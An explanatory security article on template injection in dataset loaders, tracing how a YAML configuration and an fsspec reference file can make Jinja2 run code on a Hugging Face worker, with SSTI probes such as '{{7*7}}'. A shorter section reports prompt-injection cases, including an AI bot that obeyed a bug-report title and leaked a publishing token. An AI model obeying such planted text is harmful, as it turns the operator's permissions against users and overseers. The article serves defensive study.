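# Template injection in data-processing agents: how a configuration file can run code

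## How automated data processing comes to act on a stranger's file

Template injection is an attack on software that fills in text templates. A template is text containing expressions, and a template engine is a program that renders the template by replacing each expression with its result. For example, Jinja2, the main template engine for Python, renders `Total: {{ 7*7 }}` as `Total: 49`. This is harmless as long as the programmer writes the template. If an outsider writes it, the engine evaluates the outsider's expressions, and in an engine as capable as Jinja2, an expression can access enough of the surrounding program to run commands.

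The attack matters for data-processing agents, which here means any software that fetches, parses or converts files without a person checking each one. This includes conversion services whose every step a programmer fixed in advance, and language-model agents, in which a model picks its own tools as it runs. Both open files that strangers wrote, often with the same libraries. A July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models for the public, began with one such file, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

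### One dataset, from upload to web page

Hugging Face documents its pipeline in public, which makes it a convenient one to follow. Suppose somebody uploads a table of weather readings. As Hugging Face's *Build and load* defines it, a dataset is a directory that holds data files in common formats and a file called `README.md`. At the top of the README sits a block of settings in YAML, a plain-text notation for lists and named values. This block is the dataset configuration, and a simple one looks like this:

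```
configs:
- config_name: weather
  data_files:
  - split: train
    path: "readings_2024.csv"
  - split: test
    path: "readings_2025.csv"
```

The uploader wrote all of it, including the readings and the paths. To store it, the uploader needed only write access to their own repository, and no program has interpreted any of it yet.

The service starts work before anyone visits the dataset's page. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes a queue of jobs and a set of workers, the processes that take jobs from the queue and carry them out. One job lists the dataset's splits, which are named portions such as training and test data. Another extracts the first 100 rows of each split. The heaviest job downloads the dataset, converts it to Parquet (a format that stores tables column by column) and publishes the result. The uploader triggered these jobs, but they run as Hugging Face's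 processes with Hugging Face's permissions. The weather table has therefore crossed a trust boundary, a line where material passes from a party with few permissions to a process with more.

A worker has access that an uploader lacks. Workers usually run in containers. A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates, with its own view of the disk and its own limits on memory and network. It holds the worker's program code and its environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Hugging Face uses them for settings such as the maximum number of jobs to start per user. Operators of online services commonly use them for passwords and access tokens too, because it is convenient, and any code in the process can normally read them. The service that runs the worker may have wider access as well. Hugging Face's *Data Studio* offers the table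 viewer for private datasets to paying customers, which implies that some credential in the service can read private repositories.

Next the worker needs a loader, the library code that reads a configuration and turns it into instructions for finding and decoding data. Hugging Face publishes one as a Python library that anyone can run. In version 4.8.4, according to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, the loader finds the most common file format in the dataset and picks the matching "builder", such as the one for CSV or JSON. It then assigns files to splits based on their names or the YAML configuration. The uploader's text and file names therefore determine which of the operator's code runs and on which data, though at least in this design the uploader does not write that code.

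The builder then opens the files. According to Hugging Face, its download component accepts either a web address or a local path, fetches the file, and unpacks archives. This suits a researcher with a laptop, who can use the same function call to load a spreadsheet from the laptop or a dataset from a remote server. Unless the caller specifies otherwise, the library also looks for an access token in the user's home directory and uses it for remote files. When the loader runs on a worker, however, the local disk and any token on it belong to the operator. Whether a stranger's configuration can get a given loader to open a given local path depends on the loader's checks.

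Finally, the worker converts what it has read into a table with typed columns and returns it. The first rows go into a database, from which the website serves them to visitors. *Parquet at HuggingFace*, a portfolio page by a developer who worked on the feature, says the Parquet files go to a special branch of the dataset's own repository. Hugging Face says it automatically converts the first 5GB of every dataset not already in Parquet, and that a bot then opens a discussion in the repository with links to the converted files. The service publishes the table with its own permissions, but the table still contains whatever the uploader's files and configuration led the worker to read.

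### Why a data file contains instructions

A format that held only values would be much easier to secure, but designers add instructions for practical reasons. Listing ten thousand files by hand is tedious, so the configuration accepts patterns such as `data/*.csv`. If the file names include the year, a programmer may use a template such as `readings_{{ year }}.csv`. A scientific archive may be too large to copy, so its format allows an external reference, an entry that tells the software reading it to fetch part of the content from another file.

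For formats that no existing builder can decode, Hugging Face's library let a dataset ship a loading script, which is a Python program. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* explains that the library does not run such scripts by default "for security reasons", and that the caller must pass `trust_remote_code` to allow them. Anyone who types that name can see that there is a risk, but a field called `path` gives no such sign, although it is also an instruction to the program that reads it.

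Hatagale, in *What is ML data-loader injection?*, groups together template expressions, external file references and protocol specifications (descriptions of how to fetch bytes from elsewhere), because each lets whoever wrote the file direct the loader. Hatagale adds that teams tend to treat parsing as harmless. This is understandable, because the word "data" describes what people mean to do with a file, but what happens to the file depends on the program that opens it. A CSV reader treats `{{ 7*7 }}` as nine characters of text, while Jinja2 evaluates it to 49.

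The usual integrity checks are designed to catch broken downloads and datasets that have changed since their authors described them. When Hugging Face's library loads a dataset, it compares the number of splits, the number of rows and the list of files with what it expects. It can also compare checksums, but Hugging Face leaves this off by default. A malicious configuration that arrives intact passes all of these checks. Hugging Face also scans dataset repositories for malware, but a one-line path in a YAML block does not look much like malware.

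### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the worker's position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an outsider induces to use its own permissions on the outsider's behalf. The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

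Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own permission to write in the directory, with no way to mark which one applied to which file. Engineers could forbid output to other directories, but users have good reasons to want it there. They could forbid output to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to amend the compiler each time a new one appeared. Hardy preferred to replace file names with "capabilities", objects that each identify one file and grant access to it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler can write the user's output only to that file.

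The compiler's code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became faulty later, when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. A data loader that opens any path it receives can become vulnerable in the same way. On a laptop, the person who chooses the path usually also owns the disk, so there is nothing to steal. If the same library runs on a worker that holds service tokens and accepts configurations from the public, it has a vulnerability, even though nobody has changed its code.

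### Reading files and running code

An attacker who manipulates a worker can cause disclosure or execution. In disclosure, the worker reads data it should have kept private, and the attacker receives it. Paths and external references tend to lead to disclosure. In execution, the worker runs the attacker's instructions with all of the worker's permissions. Loading scripts lead directly to execution, as do template expressions when the engine gives them enough access.

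Code execution is worse than disclosure, because code that runs in the worker can usually read the worker's files too. But disclosure usually helps the attacker go further. Environment variables may contain tokens, which an attacker can often use from another machine, and the worker's source code shows how the loader treats each field of a configuration. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the attacker in the July 2026 intrusion got both results from one loader, using a file read to obtain the worker's secrets and source code and a Jinja2 injection to execute code.

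### Template injection is not prompt injection

Template injection and prompt injection have similar names, and a system that contains a language model can be vulnerable to both. In template injection, an interpreter evaluates the text, even if no language model reads the file or the system doesn't contain one. In prompt injection, a language model reads text from an outsider and acts on it as if it were an instruction from the model's operator or user.

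David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (grith.ai blog, 2026) reports a more damaging case from 2026, in which an attacker put a prompt into the title of a bug report. An AI bot sorting the reports acted on the prompt, which let the attacker obtain the token needed to publish a tampered version of a programming tool. Text can also mislead a model when its author means no harm. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, relays a demonstration in which researchers found 120 sites whose `llms.txt` files (guides for AI agents) pointed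 to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names, and within an hour their test code was running at a Fortune 500 company.

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the outsider's text to the database separately, as a value that is never interpreted as a command. Templates allow the same protection in principle, if the programmer writes the template and the stranger's text enters only as a value. Language models have no such separation, because they process a prompt as a single run of tokens and predict the next one. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He advises limiting what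 a model can do after it has read untrusted text, ideally to what the text's author could have done anyway. The same rule would suit a file-conversion worker.

Testers can mistake one attack for the other. If someone types `{{ 7*7 }}` into a chatbot and gets back 49, a template engine may have evaluated the expression before the model saw it, or the model may have done the multiplication itself. To find out which happened, the tester has to look at the text that reached the model.

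In a language-model agent that calls a loader, even a model that is excellent at ignoring suspicious instructions offers little protection against template injection. The loader evaluates the field when it opens the dataset, and the model may see only the resulting table.

### What automation changes

Many people were harmed by opening untrusted files long before data pipelines existed. But a person who opens a dataset by hand can at least notice that a weather table refers to a file in a system directory. An unattended worker process detects this only if a programmer wrote a check for it.

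Automated processing also makes repeated attempts easy. If one configuration fails, the uploader can change a line and upload another dataset, which the service will also try to convert. Any error message the service displays helps with the next attempt. A cap on jobs per user slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop them. Attackers can use automation too, and Hugging Face warned after the intrusion that AI-driven tools make long, multi-stage campaigns easier to run.

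Automatic publication also helps the attacker get stolen data out of the network. Many networks block this step by refusing outgoing connections from machines that don't need them, but a conversion service has to send its results somewhere. If the worker reads a private file into a row of the table, the service may put that row on a public web page, where the uploader can read it.

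## How a template engine turns text into running code

Suppose the person who uploaded the weather readings changes one line of the dataset configuration:

```
path: "readings_{{ 7*7 }}.csv"
```

If a later step passes this value to Jinja2, the engine translates the whole template into a Python function and runs it, rather than just replacing the text between braces. The string goes through five stages: source text, tokens, a syntax tree, Python code and execution.

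### From a string to a Python function

A program that uses Jinja2 first creates an `Environment`, an object that holds the engine's settings. Most programs then load templates by name from a directory that ships with the program, so the program's developers wrote the templates. But Jinja's *API*, the official documentation for programmers, also describes `from_string()`, a function that compiles whatever string it receives. A loader that renders a configuration field would use this function or something like it.

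The lexer goes first. It splits the source text into tokens, the smallest units that mean something in the template language, much like words and punctuation marks. With the names that appear in Debian's *lexer.py*, a copy of that part of Jinja2, and with the spaces dropped, the tokens are:

```
data            readings_
variable_begin  {{
integer         7
mul             *
integer         7
variable_end    }}
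data            .csv
```

Jinja2's lexer marks text outside the braces as `data`, which Jinja2 copies to the output unchanged, and treats text inside the braces as code. The lexer separates the two by their characters alone, without any information about who wrote them.

Next, the parser arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which records what belongs to what:

```
Template
  Output
    TemplateData  "readings_"
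    Mul
      Const  7
      Const  7
    TemplateData  ".csv"
```

The `Mul` node stands for multiplication. In the source code that Mozilla hosts, Jinja2 maps the asterisk to `operator.mul`, Python's own multiplication. Jinja2 has no arithmetic of its own, and other operations in a template are usually Python operations too, written slightly differently.

Jinja2's compiler then turns the tree into Python code. On the way, an optimizer looks for expressions whose value cannot change and replaces them with their results, as the comments in Debian's *optimizer.py* explain. According to Jinja, the optimizer is on by default. Since seven times seven is always 49, the generated function is very short. Without some housekeeping lines, it looks like this:

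```python
def root(context):
    yield 'readings_49.csv'
```

So Jinja2 has done the multiplication before anyone asks for the finished text. A program that compiles a stranger's template merely to check that it is valid has therefore already evaluated part of it. (Stopping after the parser would avoid this, because `parse()` only returns the tree.)

A template with a variable in it leaves more work for later. For `readings_{{ year }}.csv`, the generated code is roughly:

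```python
def root(context):
    year = context.resolve('year')
    yield 'readings_'
    yield str(year)
    yield '.csv'
```

In the last stage, Jinja2 executes the generated code. It passes the code to Python's built-in `compile()` function and then passes the result to `exec()`, which can run arbitrary Python. The documentation of config-ninja, a configuration tool, reproduces the Jinja2 source for this step. Executing the code defines the function `root`. When the program calls `render()`, Jinja2 calls `root`, joins the pieces it yields and returns the string `readings_49.csv`.

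All of this happens inside the worker process. Jinja2 does not start a second process with fewer permissions, so the operating system cannot distinguish the template's code from the worker's own.

### The same text as a value and as a template

Whether a stranger's text gets this treatment depends on where the programmer puts it. The following lines use the same text twice:

```python
from jinja2 import Environment
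env = Environment()
text = "{{ 7*7 }}"      # a stranger wrote this

env.from_string("Station: {{ name }}").render(name=text)
# 'Station: {{ 7*7 }}'

env.from_string("Station: " + text).render()
# 'Station: 49'
```

In the first call, Jinja2 has already compiled the template when the stranger's text arrives as the value of `name`, and the generated function only copies that value to the output. The text never passes through the lexer, so its braces have no effect. In the second call, the programmer joins the text to the template before Jinja2 compiles it, so the stranger's text can add code to the program.

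*An Assessment of the Overlooked Dangers of Template Engines* (Pisu, Maiorca and Giacinto, 2024) compares a safe and an unsafe version of a web page that greets people by name. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary use. For a visitor called John, both produce "Welcome, John!", and both would pass a test suite full of normal names.

The stranger's text may also end up inside braces that the programmer wrote. Suppose a tool lets users choose which column to display and builds the template as `"{{ " + column + " }}"`. A user who enters `7*7`, without braces, gets 49. Jinja2 also has a function for evaluating bare expressions, `compile_expression()`, which its documentation describes as useful for template "configuration files". The function treats its entire input as code, so `7*7` in such a field returns the number 49. This is reasonable for configuration that an operator writes, but risky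 when the same field comes from an upload.

### Rendering twice

A programmer can pass the stranger's text correctly, as a value, and still end up executing it:

```python
first = env.from_string("Station: {{ name }}").render(name=text)
# 'Station: {{ 7*7 }}'

env.from_string(first).render()
# 'Station: 49'
```

The first call is the safe one from the earlier example. But `render()` returns an ordinary Python string, with no record of which characters came from the programmer and which from the stranger. `from_string()` accepts any string, so the second call compiles the whole string, including the stranger's text.

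People make this mistake for sensible reasons. Configurations often define one setting in terms of another, so a tool may render the text repeatedly until no braces remain. Sometimes one program renders and saves a file, and a second program, perhaps from another team, loads it as a template. Jinja2's `DebugUndefined` setting leaves a placeholder such as `{{ year }}` in the output when a variable has no value yet. This is useful for filling in a template in two steps, but any value inserted in the first step becomes template source in the second.

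Reviewers can easily miss this because the two calls may be in different files and the first is correct by itself. The second call may also run long after the first. Pisu and colleagues call an injection "persistent" when the server stores the text and puts it into a template later, which fits an uploaded dataset well. The fix is to render once, or to pass the first result to the second template as a value.

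### Why HTML escaping does not help

Many programmers first think of escaping the text. HTML escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, mainly angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks, with codes that browsers display as plain characters. It is the standard defence against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an outsider gets a script into a web page and visitors' browsers run it. Jinja2 can escape text automatically, but this feature is off by default, according to Jinja's documentation.

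Autoescaping does not prevent template injection. The expression `{{ 7*7 }}` contains none of the characters that escaping replaces, because designers chose template syntax that would not clash with ordinary HTML, as Kettle (2015) points out in *Server-Side Template Injection*. Escaping also happens too late, since Jinja2 evaluates the expression before it escapes the result and writes it to the output. The unsafe call above therefore still returns `Station: 49` with autoescaping on.

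A programmer could instead escape the text before adding it to the template. This would break attacks that need quotation marks, but arithmetic, attribute access and many function calls don't need any.

Escaping can even hide the problem. A tester who submits an HTML tag to a vulnerable page may see the browser render it as formatting and report XSS. The developer then adds escaping, the tag appears as plain text, and they close the ticket even though the engine still evaluates expressions. Kettle calls template injection "extremely easy to mistake" for XSS. A conversion worker has even less reason to rely on HTML escaping, because its output is usually file paths and tables, and no browser is involved.

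Removing the template's delimiters from the text is a better idea. Pisu and colleagues recommend it where a programmer cannot avoid putting outside text into a template. They also review a 2021 proposal by Wang and colleagues to give the engine long, random delimiters that an outsider cannot guess, so that the lexer treats `{{ 7*7 }}` as data. Developers would have to rewrite their templates and keep the delimiters secret. Neither method helps when outside text lands inside the programmer's braces, or when a service lets outsiders write templates. Passing the text as a value is simpler and doesn't depend on a filter catching everything.

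### From arithmetic to running commands

An expression that only multiplies numbers is harmless, but template engines also let expressions read attributes of objects and call functions, which can do harm. Engines allow this because people who write web pages want it. Pisu and colleagues give the example of a site that greets premium members differently. If the template can read `user.username` and call `user.isPremium()`, the page's author can write the whole condition in the template and keep the server's code short.

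In Python, those two abilities are enough to reach almost anything in the process. Besides the attributes a programmer defines, such as a user's name, every object has internal attributes that lead to its class, the classes that class inherits from, and the functions belonging to them. Debuggers and testing tools use these links to examine a program's structure. A template engine that doesn't restrict attribute access gives templates the same links.

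A function written in Python carries a reference to the global variables of the module that defined it, because it may need them when it runs. Those variables include any modules that the defining module imported. Many ordinary modules import one that can open files or start other programs, so a template that reaches an ordinary function may be a step or two away from the operating system.

The attacker also needs an object to start from, and one is always available. Jinja2 puts a set of helper functions in the scope of every template, even if the programmer passes no values to `render()`. If the programmer removed them all, the attacker could still start from quoted text inside an expression, which is a Python object with the usual internal attributes. Passing fewer variables to the template reduces what an attacker can read directly, but it does not remove every starting object.

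An attack expression begins with a harmless object, follows attributes until it reaches a function that runs commands, and calls that function. Every step is legal Python, and Jinja2 has no bug in the usual sense. In the survey by Pisu and colleagues, all the exploits of this type needed a function call. Even without a function call, reading attributes may expose passwords or settings if the programmer has given the template access to objects that hold them.

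This is why testers take a result of 49 seriously. It shows that the engine is evaluating an outsider's expression, and an unrestricted engine will evaluate a longer one too. Jinja2 has a restricted mode that blocks some of these steps, but a programmer has to turn it on.

### Where the attack got its name

James Kettle, a researcher at PortSwigger, which makes website security testing tools, presented the attack at the Black Hat USA conference on 5 August 2015, according to InfoconDB's *Server-Side Template Injection* (2015). He called it server-side template injection to distinguish it from attacks on templates that run in a visitor's browser. PortSwigger's *Server-side template injection* describes this talk as the first documentation of the technique, and Pisu and colleagues found no earlier mention in the academic literature. The vulnerability was presumably older, since programmers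 had been joining strings to templates for years.

Kettle's example was a marketing application that sends bulk email. Passing each recipient's name into a fixed greeting works fine, but letting customers write the greeting gives them control of the template. Kettle showed how to take over a server through five popular engines: FreeMarker, Velocity, Smarty, Twig and Jade. He also demonstrated previously unknown attacks on two widely used business applications. For some engines, the official documentation already described a feature that ran commands.

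Kettle also laid out a procedure that testers still follow: detect the injection, identify the engine, then find out what the engine can access. One test for identifying the engine is `{{7*'7'}}`, which multiplies a number by a piece of text. Twig returns 49 because it runs on PHP, which converts the text to a number. Jinja2 returns 7777777 because multiplying text in Python repeats it. The result reveals the underlying programming language because these engines borrow their operators from it.

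The mistake got its own number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of software flaw, only in 2021. Security tools and vulnerability reports use CWE numbers as labels. CWE-1336 covers software that puts outside input through a template engine without neutralising the parts that the engine could interpret as expressions or commands. GCVE's copy of the entry, *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine*, classes it as a kind of code injection (CWE-94) and lists AI and machine learning among the affected technologies. Its examples include a 2024 flaw in a library for running language models.

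The entry recommends choosing an engine with a sandbox or other limits, and using the sandbox. It omits the simpler fix of passing outside text as a value, which would prevent most accidental cases without a sandbox. Counts based on the label are also unreliable because, as Pisu and colleagues found, template injection is often reported under other numbers.

### How many engines allow it

Jinja2 is typical in allowing templates to run code. Pisu and colleagues examined 34 template engines in eight programming languages and found that 31 allow code execution or once did. They chose the engines by popularity on GitHub and in search results. For each one, they wrote a small, deliberately vulnerable application, tried increasingly elaborate ways to run code through it, and recorded any protections.

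| Route to code execution | Engines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following attributes and calling functions | 16 | Jinja2 |
| Special tags or functions meant for running code | 8 | Mako |
| Ordinary delimiters that accept any code | 6 | ERB |
| A bug, since fixed | 1 | Dust |
| None found | 3 | Django |

(Pisu and colleagues count seven engines under special tags and list FreeMarker, which uses a function, separately.) The three engines without a known route are Django's, Go's `html/template` and a small Python engine called Pyratemp. Pisu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find an exploit does not prove an engine is secure.

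By one count, only ten engines had any protection. Five had a sandbox, four limited the language more generally, and one blocked function calls. Seven of the ten are nevertheless among the 31 that allow or once allowed code execution, though some of the seven have since fixed the problem.

The count of ten is too low, because Pisu and colleagues list no security feature for Jinja2, although Jinja documents a sandbox mode. They can't have left it out for being optional, since they credit Smarty with a sandbox that is off by default. Their finding is correct for Jinja2's default settings, which apply unless a programmer changes them. Jinja2 had about 294 million downloads a month, the most of any engine for which they give a figure. Their list of real cases includes a Jinja2 injection at Uber in 2016 that led to code execution and earned its finder $10,000.

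Kettle holds application developers responsible for fixing this, unless an engine's makers advertise it as suitable for templates from users. FreeMarker's makers took a similar position in documentation that Kettle quotes, telling developers to treat templates as part of their source code. Pisu and colleagues disagree in their survey, arguing that engine designers should not leave security to the people who use their engines. They observe that some engines permit code execution and others don't, so designers evidently have a choice.

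Kettle's argument is stronger for accidental injection. The developer can fix it by passing the text as a value, and a safer engine would only limit the damage. But some services, such as email tools and website builders, deliberately let outsiders write templates. That feature only works if the outsider's text is template source, so the developer can't pass it as a value instead. The harm an outsider can do then depends on the engine and on the permissions of the process that runs it. A dataset loader is in the same position if its format allows templates in the configuration.

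## How a dataset configuration reaches a template engine

A dataset configuration can reach a template engine through fsspec, the library that the loader uses to open files. YAML has no template expressions of its own, but a path in the configuration can lead to a JSON file that describes pieces of other files. fsspec can open such a file, and the JSON may contain Jinja2 expressions.

### From a line of YAML to a file system

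Hugging Face's `datasets` library uses the fields of a configuration in two ways. Some fields locate the data, and most of the rest are options for the builder that decodes it. The weather dataset might have:

```
configs:
- config_name: weather
  data_files: "readings_*.csv"
  sep: ";"
```

The library expands the pattern in `data_files` into a list of files. It passes `sep` to the CSV builder, which splits each row at semicolons. A wrong `sep` garbles the table but does little other harm. A path can do more harm, because the library has to resolve what it refers to.

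This pattern is relative, so the library puts the repository's address in front of it and gets something like `hf://datasets/someone/weather/readings_*.csv`. If an address already has a prefix, such as `https://`, the library leaves it unchanged. In both cases, it passes the result to fsspec, which gives programs one interface to many kinds of storage, according to fsspec's *filesystem_spec*.

According to its *API Reference*, fsspec takes the protocol from the prefix of the address unless the calling program specifies one. The prefix `https` selects a web server, `s3` Amazon's storage service, `hf` Hugging Face, and `file` the local disk. The prefix `reference` selects a file system with no storage of its own. This file system reads a reference specification and fetches the content from the locations given there.

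Whoever writes the prefix therefore chooses which part of fsspec runs. A service that accepts any prefix also accepts ones its programmers have never heard of, and upgrades to fsspec add more. Fsspec's *Changelog* lists a file system for GitHub gists (short shared text files) added in 2025.

### What a reference file contains

The reference file system lets researchers read a small part of a large archive without copying or converting it. Climate archives, for example, often consist of very large files in formats such as NetCDF. A Python tool called kerchunk scans the archive once and records where each piece of data begins and how long it is. Software that reads Zarr, a format for arrays stored in many small pieces, can then fetch the pieces it needs from the original files.

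The Cloud-Native Geospatial Forum gives an example of such an entry in its guide:

```
"x/0": ["s3://bucket/path/", 294094376, 73825960]
```

The key, `x/0`, is the piece's name in the virtual file system. The list gives the target address, the offset (the position of the first byte) and the length in bytes. The same example describes `x` as an uncompressed array in pieces of 9,228,245 eight-byte numbers, or 73,825,960 bytes per piece.

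fsspec's *References specification* allows two other kinds of entry. A list with only an address stands for a whole file, and a plain string is the data itself. This simple format is version 0, and it contains no expressions.

Even version 0 calls for some caution, because the address may point to the local disk. In fsspec's source code, addresses without a prefix also default to the local disk, unless the caller or the reference file has selected another file system. On a worker, a stranger's JSON file can therefore specify which bytes to read from a file on the operator's disk. HDF5 files can disclose data in a similar way.

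### One rule for thousands of entries

A large archive may have millions of pieces, and a JSON file that lists them all is very long and largely repetitive. In *Can I convert my full filepaths to partially templated paths?* on GitHub, a kerchunk user complains that the tool's output is full of long paths with the same beginning. The user had also created the file on Windows and wanted to open it on Linux, where the data had a different path.

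Version 1 of the specification adds two fields to deal with this. The `templates` field gives names to pieces of text, such as the beginning of an address, so that a user can change it in one place. The `gen` field holds rules that generate entries. A version 1 file for the weather archive could look like this:

```
{
  "version": 1,
  "templates": {"archive": "https://example.org/weather"},
  "gen": [{
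    "key": "temperature/{{ i }}",
    "url": "{{ archive }}/readings.nc",
    "offset": "{{ (i + 1) * 1000 }}",
    "length": "1000",
    "dimensions": {"i": {"stop": 5}}
  }]
}
```

The `dimensions` field makes `i` run from 0 to 4. For each value, fsspec renders the key, the address, the offset and the length:

| `i` | Key | Offset | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `temperature/0` | 1000 | 1000 |
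| 1 | `temperature/1` | 2000 | 1000 |
| 2 | `temperature/2` | 3000 | 1000 |
| 3 | `temperature/3` | 4000 | 1000 |
| 4 | `temperature/4` | 5000 | 1000 |

The offset expression is the one in fsspec's documentation, which defines each of these four fields as a "jinja-str", a string that Jinja2 or an equivalent engine renders. Software that reads the format must therefore include a template engine to follow the specification.

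If a rule has several dimensions, fsspec goes through every combination of their values. Two dimensions of 1,000 values each produce a million entries and four million renderings from a few lines of JSON. This compactness makes the feature attractive, but it also lets a stranger keep a worker busy with little effort.

Real archives often don't suit such rules. *Experiments with Kerchunk* (2023), a blog post from CEDA, a British environmental data centre, describes an ideal case in which one rule generates 100 pieces of 1,000 bytes each. The rule works only if the pieces are equal in size and evenly spaced. CEDA found that they rarely are in compressed NetCDF files, because some data compresses better than other data.

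### Which fields fsspec renders

Version 2026.4.0 of fsspec uses `jinja2.Template` for all four text fields in a `gen` rule. This class compiles strings with Jinja2's default settings, without the template sandbox. Even the example's length, `1000`, goes through the engine, so the five entries above take 20 renderings.

All this happens when a program opens the reference file, even if it never reads any data or lists the file names. A worker that opens a stranger's reference file only to inspect it therefore still evaluates the stranger's expressions.

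fsspec has an option called `simple_templates`, which is supposed to replace names with their values and leave Jinja2 out of it. In version 2026.4.0, this option affects only the addresses in ordinary entries. The code for `gen` ignores it, so a careful programmer who had turned simple replacement on would still have run unrestricted Jinja2 on a stranger's rule.

The fsspec source code later changed to render templates with `SandboxedEnvironment`, Jinja2's sandbox class, and to skip `gen` rules when simple replacement is on, which is the default.

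| Text in the reference file | Version 2026.4.0 | Later source, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Key, address, offset and length in a `gen` rule | Unrestricted Jinja2 | Ignored |
| `templates` values containing `{{` | Unrestricted Jinja2 | Sandboxed Jinja2 |
| Addresses in ordinary entries, if the file has `templates` | Simple replacement or unrestricted Jinja2, depending on the option | Simple replacement |
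| Offsets and lengths in ordinary entries | Copied unchanged | Copied unchanged |

In the later version of fsspec, a stranger's expression can still reach the Jinja2 engine under the default settings, as the second row of the table shows, though it now runs in a sandbox. If the caller has not specified a storage system or protocol, fsspec inspects the `templates` values to find out which protocol they use, and it renders any value that contains double braces. A comment in the source is therefore slightly too optimistic in calling the default "the safe option" and saying that it does no Jinja2 interpreting.

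For simple replacement, fsspec turns double braces into single ones and passes the text to Python's `format()` method. An entry containing `{{7*7}}` then causes an error, because `format()` looks for a value named `7*7` and finds none. `format()` can't call functions, so it is much weaker than unrestricted Jinja2, but it does let the text read attributes of the objects it receives. This could expose private data if those objects lead to it. Looking up each name in a dictionary and inserting the matching text would avoid the problem.

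### The integer check comes too late

An offset has to be a whole number, and fsspec does check this. In simplified form, the code in version 2026.4.0 is:

```python
text = jinja2.Template(gen["offset"]).render(i=i)
offset = int(text)
```

When `i` is 2, Jinja2 renders `{{ (i + 1) * 1000 }}` as the text `3000`, and `int()` converts it to a number. If the field contains `{{ 'north' }}`, Jinja2 returns `north` and `int()` raises an error. A reviewer who sees `int()` around the field could easily conclude that the code accepts only numbers.

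Jinja2 evaluates the expression before `int()` receives the resulting text, so `int()` keeps non-numeric values out of the rest of the program but can't prevent any harm the expression does. An expression could run a command and then return 3000, and the resulting entry would look like all the others. If it returned something `int()` couldn't convert, the worker would report a malformed dataset, perhaps without anybody realising that the command had run.

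The failed check can also leak the result of the expression. Python's error message for `int()` quotes the text it could not convert, so the uploader can read the result if the service shows them loading errors.

fsspec makes another check in the same order. A `gen` rule must have both an offset and a length, or neither. fsspec raises an error if one is missing, but it has rendered the key and the address by that point.

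Validating the JSON beforehand helps only if the validation covers the contents of the strings. The specification defines a `gen` offset as a string, so an attack expression would also pass a type check. A validator could accept only digits, variable names, brackets and a few arithmetic signs, which would be enough for the example.

A better format would replace the expression with two numbers, a start of 1000 and a step of 1000, which define the same series of offsets. The `dimensions` field already works this way, with whole numbers for `start`, `stop` and `step`. fsspec passes them to Python's `range()`, which rejects text without evaluating it. If offsets worked this way, an uploader could still supply a wrong number but could not inject template code through this field.

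The format's users might not miss the expressions much. According to comments in fsspec, every reference file that kerchunk produces works with simple replacement. JuliaIO, which maintains file-reading packages for the Julia programming language, offers a reader that supports neither `gen` rules with templates nor complex Jinja2 in ordinary entries. For large archives, fsspec also documents a way to store references in Parquet, with columns for the address, offset, size and any raw data. This version lists every piece, including irregular ones that a formula can't describe, and relies on compression to keep the files small.

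### Loading scripts and what their removal left behind

Uploaders used to be able to run code much more directly, because early versions of `datasets` downloaded a dataset's loading script and ran it when somebody loaded the dataset. Later versions required the caller to agree by passing `trust_remote_code`. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for loading scripts. Datasets that depended on a script now need files that a standard builder can read, often with a YAML configuration that specifies which files belong together.

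Removing loading scripts was a good change. A loading script is a program by design, so a service that runs one for a stranger can only try to contain it. The library no longer imports Python that an uploader wrote.

However, the library still follows the uploader's paths, and removing scripts did not remove the interpreters in the libraries that open those paths. Suppose the weather configuration points to a reference file and neither `datasets` nor the service rejects the prefix. The loader calls fsspec, which reads the JSON and, in affected versions, passes the `gen` fields to Jinja2. The repository contains only YAML and JSON, so a scan for uploaded Python files finds nothing. According to Hugging Face, a Jinja2 injection in a loader was one of two entry points in the July 2026 intrusion.

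The caller also loses the chance to refuse that `trust_remote_code` offered. In fsspec 2026.4.0, no setting turned off the rendering of `gen` rules.

The injection works only if Jinja2 is installed on the machine. fsspec doesn't require Jinja2 and imports it only when needed, so on a worker without it, the attempt fails with an import error. But the machine-learning library PyTorch requires Jinja2, so many machines that process AI datasets have it.

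### What changed in 2026

fsspec appears to have changed its behaviour shortly before the intrusion. The entry for version 2026.6.0 in its *Changelog* includes the line "Don't parse refFS templates by default", where "refFS" is the reference file system. It appears under "Other", next to a repair to the project's automated tests, and says nothing about security. fsspec's version numbers follow the calendar, so the release presumably dates from June.

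People who used fsspec through `datasets` did not necessarily get the new version. A Python package can set an upper limit on the versions of other packages it accepts, to prevent surprises when those packages change. According to *Dataset Features*, the release notes for `datasets` 4.6.0, that release raised its limit for fsspec to 2026.2.0, so an ordinary installation would have excluded fsspec 2026.6.0. The fsspec changelog lists no change to template handling between 2026.2.0 and 2026.4.0, so 2026.2.0 presumably rendered `gen` rules without a sandbox too.

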